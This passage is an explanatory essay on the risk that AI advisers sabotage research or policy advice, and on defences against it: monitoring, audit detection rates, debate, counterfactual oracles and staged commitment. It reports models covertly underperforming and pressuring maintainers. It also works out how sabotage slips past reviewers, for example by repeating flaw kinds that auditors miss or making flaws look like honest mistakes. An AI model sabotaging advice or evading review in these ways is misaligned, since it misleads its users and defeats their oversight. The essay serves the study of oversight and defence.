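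| She asks the same model to check | The check can repeat the omission | Action that no person knows about |
| One model advises many people | Each person sees one case, and all may err in the same direction | Simultaneous action everywhere, since people decide at different times and some decline |
| There is more advice than attention | She approves things she has not read | Very little, apart from some delay |

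People can easily end up relying on a model to check itself. If the researcher asks the adviser whether the second experiment has any weaknesses, the answer is more advice from the same source. Companies do something similar on a larger scale. At Anthropic, a person must review code before it joins the company's shared codebases, and Claude also reviews it but cannot block it. In February 2026, automatic monitors checked at least a tenth of most employees' requests to the company's coding assistant. The monitors used Claude Opus 4.5 to check work that came mostly from Opus 4.6. An older model is a more independent reviewer than the model itself, but it may well share some of the newer model's tendencies. For outside customers, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ways for people to report problems, so a researcher elsewhere would have had to notice the problem herself.

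When one model advises many people, the danger is that they all make the same mistake. Suppose that 100 ministries each choose between two training schemes, and that each has a 10% chance of getting bad advice. With separate advisers, about ten ministries choose the worse scheme, and they can see that the other ninety are doing better. If all of them consult one model, there is a 90% chance that they all choose well and a 10% chance that they all choose badly. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but if the model's advice is bad, no ministry has a better result to compare with its own.

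Copies of a model with the same disposition can all give the same bad advice without communicating. Anthropic thinks that copies would struggle to coordinate a complicated plan, because they would have to pass it along in plain text through channels that people or automatic monitors read. This is a good reason to doubt an elaborate plot, but it doesn't apply to bad advice that needs no coordination.

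Even a careful reviewer can add little protection when a model gives more advice than she has time to check. If she spends 90 minutes on each recommendation, she can review about 26 in a 40-hour week. If the model produces 260 that week, and her reviews catch 17% of flaws, as the auditors' did in the Redwood study, she will catch less than 2% of all the flaws. If she approves the other 234 without reading them, the model is in effect acting alone on those.

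### Would one discovered flaw expose the rest?

Anthropic argues that, even with such low detection rates, one discovery would prompt a search for the rest. A few unambiguous cases could also lead the company to modify the model heavily, monitor it more closely or remove it from important work.

A reviewer who misses most flaws will still probably find at least one if the model has to plant many. Suppose it plants ten and she has an independent 17% chance of finding each one. Her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Even a reviewer who catches only 2% of flaws has an 87% chance of finding at least one in a hundred. But targeted sabotage is dangerous because it may need only a few flaws, and if there is just one, the first reviewer will miss it 83% of the time.

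The calculation also assumes that missing one flaw makes a reviewer no more likely to miss the next. Shenoy and colleagues found that misses were concentrated on certain flaws. Of the 33 flaws, 19 were never fully identified by any human auditor, while two were fully identified by most of the auditors who encountered them. As a rough approximation, suppose reviewers can never find 58% of the kinds of flaw and have a 40% chance of finding any other flaw. The average chance of finding a flaw is still 17%. If the AI picks each flaw at random from all the kinds, the chance of finding at least one of ten flaws is still 84%. If all ten are of the same kind, it falls to 42%.

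| Flaws planted | Chance of finding at least one, if each is drawn at random | Chance of finding at least one, if all are the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 33% |
| 10 | 84% | 42% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 42% |

A model might well repeat one kind of flaw, since copies of it tend to reason similarly. It might also choose a kind that it predicts reviewers will miss. The human saboteur in the Redwood study could partly predict which attacks auditors would miss. The saboteur's ratings of how easy each attack would be to detect correlated at 0.53 with the auditors' success, though this is a very rough estimate because only eleven attacks were rated.

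Finding a flaw will start a wider search only if the reviewer suspects sabotage. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 projects, and 1% of them are sabotaged. At one cut-off, the auditors in the Redwood study raised an alarm for 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones. At those rates, the laboratory's reviewers would raise 51 correct alarms and 3,069 false ones, so only about 1.6% of alarms would be correct. Investigating each alarm for a week would take one person about 60 years. For half the alarms to be correct, the reviewers would have to flag only about 0.5% of honest projects while still flagging 51% of sabotaged ones.

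The laboratory would not notice the sabotage from the total number of alarms either, because reviewers would flag 31.2% of all projects, compared with 31% if every project were honest. Counting alarms would work better against a model that sabotaged every project, because reviewers would then flag 51%, but the laboratory would need to know how often reviewers normally flag honest work of the same kind.

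Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when a discovery shows that the sabotage was deliberate. If a model writes in its reasoning that it will withhold a repair, or invents identities to press a maintainer into accepting its code, the reviewer doesn't need to wonder whether it made an honest mistake. Catching one such attempt in ten could be enough. The base-rate calculation matters more when the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake. In the flaw that auditors caught most often in the finetuning project, the saboteur had set the learning rate (how much a model changes with each training step) far too low, which a tired student could also have done.

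A laboratory could search the whole project whenever it finds a serious flaw, so that it doesn't have to judge motives. This makes sense when a major decision depends on the results, and Anthropic already tests findings in more ways as it relies on them more. Such a search may still fail, as the auditors' search did in the finetuning project. If a project has three major flaws and a reviewer has an independent 17% chance of finding each, she will find all three in about one of every 200 reviews.

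### Tests, repeated experiments and rival advisers

Some remedies do not require anyone to know why the advice is bad. The researcher could ask the model to include a prediction with each recommendation, such as what the second experiment will show under each of two possible explanations. She can compare these predictions with simulations before spending any money, and with the result afterwards. This makes careless advice easier to catch and lets her score the adviser's record.

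But a saboteur can correctly predict the results of an experiment that isn't worth running. Accepting only testable advice could also lead her to the wrong project, because the most valuable of her three experiments may be the one whose result is hardest to predict.

Repeating an experiment is a more direct check. Shenoy and colleagues suggest having a weaker AI attempt the research without seeing the original results, then using its findings to audit them. They did not test this. Suppose honest research answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and sabotaged research always gets it wrong. An honest repeat would contradict 80% of the sabotaged results and 32% of the honest ones. If 1% of projects are sabotaged, only about 2.5% of contradictions would involve sabotage. Still, whenever the two results differ, the researcher knows that one is wrong and can investigate before relying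 on either.

The repeat has to start from the research question, because copying the original plan can copy its flaw. One project in the Redwood study asked whether an attacker could hide a political bias in a model by supplying some of its training answers. In the honest version, the attack worked when the answers came from a model given a written instruction to be conservative, but much less well when they came from a model trained to be conservative. The saboteur used only the trained model and concluded that filtering out political content defeated the attack. Anyone who reran that code would probably get the same misleading result, whereas someone who started from the question might try both kinds of model.

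Doing everything twice is expensive, so the researcher might instead ask a model from another developer. If the two models have unrelated hidden aims, those aims are unlikely to lead both to favour the same bad experiment. The models may still make the same unintended errors, since developers train them on much of the same public text and reward similar answers. And if the models disagree, the researcher has to decide which to believe, although she asked them because she could not rank the experiments herself.

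### Debate between models

Debate is a proposal for using such disagreements. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know less than either decides between them. If one model leaves out an important fact, its opponent should have a reason to mention it.

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In earlier experiments where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate in consultancies than in debates. Many of the human judges' mistakes in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

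Much of the early evidence for debate came from questions about a passage that only the debaters, not the judge, could read. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this situation. Later results were much less consistent when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. This suggests that debate could help the researcher more with her one-sided literature summary than with her choice of experiment. An opponent could name the four missing findings, and she could look them up. But if she has already read all three designs and still cannot rank them, an opponent may have no missing document to show her.

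*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people without hiding a source text from them. The questions were about obscure developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange generated by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

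| What the participants used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate clearly helped, but the single adviser did not. Even so, people who read a debate did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The single adviser argued for the wrong statement as often as the right one, so it was less useful than a real adviser that is usually honest. When participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant.

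Having several judges discuss a debate can also do harm. In groups of similar AI judges, minorities gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The pattern reversed when the judges were more varied. If the researcher replaces herself with a panel of models, she should therefore not assume that adding copies of the same model will help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of a judge with stronger models, and made those judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic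 said.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a critic. A person could easily make the same mistake by relying on a second opinion instead of checking. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all the tasks had answers that a program could verify. Still, a single independent critique helped about as much as a longer exchange, so the researcher could get much of the benefit by asking a second model for its strongest objection and then checking that objection.

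Developers could also use debate in training to stop a model from learning to give answers that merely look good to its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer, whereas without one the model increasingly won approval for wrong answers. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when training used the true answers.

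The researchers also instructed the model to behave as if it were misaligned. Training still raised its accuracy, and debate still outperformed the version without a critic. This is encouraging for correcting a disposition early, but an instruction in a prompt may be much easier to train away than an aim the model picked up earlier. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real flaw.

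### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the honest debater is as capable as its opponent and the judge is fair. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

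Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater uses a standard test to prove that it has smaller prime factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that no such factor lies below *X* and none lies above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without an enormous computation. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof must likewise contain an error somewhere.

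Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, who might realise that factoring the number is much harder than checking the proof. They thought the physics arguments were a more serious problem. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows where the error is. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. In the other 98% of cases, she sees 20 correct steps, just as she would in an honest argument. They concluded that debate can establish a claim only if the argument for it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and that many important decisions have no such argument.

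*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way around the problem. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the error. The prover must then pick a claim and argue that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover cannot show that any of the probabilities is unreasonable, the estimator wins.

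An obfuscated argument therefore no longer benefits from having a flaw that nobody can find. The estimator can give low probabilities to the doubtful claims, and the prover has no reliable way to object because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover has.

However, some correct arguments also lose. The honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change greatly when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true and each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If each has a 99% chance, it is only 37% likely. A judge who cannot tell 99% from 99.9% should not rely on such an argument. An argument supported by 100 separate tests, most of which could fail without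 changing the conclusion, would be much safer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the method to reject unstable arguments, even correct ones. That is reasonable for safety, but it could rule out much of the advice that people most want, since a recommendation about a ten-year policy often depends on a long chain of uncertain claims. The guarantee also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and it holds on average over many questions, while a targeted saboteur may need to succeed on only one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and corrected the mistake.

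### Restricting what an oracle can gain

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried instead to remove the adviser's reason to mislead. They considered an extremely intelligent oracle that would say anything to get people to release it, and assumed that at least one possible answer would get it released.

Their counterfactual oracle predicts a quantity such as a company's profit. Usually, the system shuts it down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits until the true profit is known, and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy. The reward is

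*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it does not, *F* is the true value, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a scoring rule under which the oracle does best by stating the value it actually expects, such as minus the squared error. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. It does best by answering as if nobody would ever read it.

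This also prevents self-fulfilling predictions. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke invented companies whose profits depended partly on the published forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 70% of that (4.2) plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would do best to predict 10.5, since the company would then earn 4.2 plus 6.3, while a counterfactual oracle predicts 6, the profit without a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future dangers want the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because they hope to prevent what the oracle warns about.

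The counterfactual oracle is useful only for questions whose answers an automatic system can eventually score. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people would have to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. A ministry would occasionally have to choose a training scheme without the advice, then wait ten years to score the hidden advice. If the system hid one answer in 100 and the oracle needed 1,000 scored examples to learn from, the ministry would have to ask 100,000 questions.

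Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people think are safe. This stops it from writing a manipulative essay. But the researcher's question already has only three possible answers, and the harm comes from recommending the wrong one.

They considered a nearly identical case, in which an oracle recommends one research project from a list. People could fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The researcher would have to pay for a second experiment, but she would learn how an experiment the oracle didn't recommend turns out, which her records normally don't show. The reward must depend only on the current answer, because an oracle that optimized for later rewards could give a series of answers that are dangerous in combination even if each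 is harmless alone. Two oracles that each supply half of an answer could also produce a dangerous combination, unless people can check the first half before asking for the second.

Both designs assume that the oracle pursues the reward its designers give it. A language model may have acquired some other aim in training, and changing its reward for an answer would not necessarily remove that aim. The designs therefore protect better against a model that manipulates people to score well than against one that gives bad advice to serve another aim.

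### Committing in stages

The researcher can also limit the damage without trusting the adviser. She could start the second experiment with a two-week pilot and continue only if it goes well, instead of committing six months at the outset. If the pilot exposed 60% of bad designs, a bad design would waste an average of 2.7 months instead of six, because she would usually stop after two weeks. The pilot would also give her real data and a second chance to notice a problem.

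This works only if the pilot tests the part that is likely to fail. A two-week run might show that the equipment works and the measurements are precise without revealing that the experiment can't separate two possible causes. If the model designs the pilot, its choice of what to test is also advice. Further stages add little if each repeats the same check. People are often reluctant to stop a project they have spent money on, so it helps to decide beforehand what result would end it.

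Some decisions, such as signing a treaty, have no reversible version. Anthropic thinks most routes to a catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible. That gives people time to respond to an attack that sets off alarms, but a few days would rarely be enough to discover that a plausible policy recommendation was wrong.

### What keeps human experts honest

An optimist can reply that societies have always depended on experts whom their clients cannot check. Few patients can judge whether they need an operation, but most are still right to see a surgeon. A harmed patient can sue, another surgeon can give a second opinion, and a surgeon with a bad reputation gets fewer referrals. These protections work even when the patient doesn't understand surgery, but only if somebody detects bad work some of the time and the surgeon cares about the consequences.

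This argument shows that people can benefit from advisers who know more than they do without verifying every piece of advice. But it depends on how these institutions would affect a model, which is not a party to lawsuits and has no career.

Liability would act mainly on the developer. It could push the developer to run tests that no user could afford, but might also discourage it from looking for problems that it would then have to disclose. The surgeon knows about the possible lawsuit when she decides whether to operate, but liability affects the model only if the developer retrains or replaces it. Someone must also show that the advice was bad, as with other credence goods, before liability can apply.

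Reputation carries over less well from human experts to AI models. A surgeon's record is evidence about her next operation because her skills and motives stay much the same, but a new model can differ greatly from the one whose reputation it inherits. For example, nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol's record indicated that Astra would covertly underperform. The threat of withdrawal might restrain a model that wanted to stay in use, but it would give that model a reason to avoid getting caught rather than a reason to be honest. It would not restrain a model that worked badly because a task made it uneasy.

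Rivalry probably carries over best. Competing developers have a commercial reason to expose one another's faults, and a user can ask for a second opinion in seconds. However, companies compete most on qualities customers can see. A customer who cannot tell a good experimental design from a poor one may prefer the adviser that writes more clearly or agrees with her more often.

AI advisers also have the advantage over human ones that people can test them on the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time. Nobody could do this with a surgeon and a patient, but OpenAI's matched coding tasks for Astra showed that it is possible with a model. An outside evaluator could test advice the same way, by asking a model to choose between experiments in pairs of cases that differ only in whether the result matters for AI safety. A consistent difference in its choices would be evidence that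 no single user could collect, although a model that recognised the comparison might hide it. The evaluator would need extensive access to the model, money to run thousands of cases, and permission to publish the findings.
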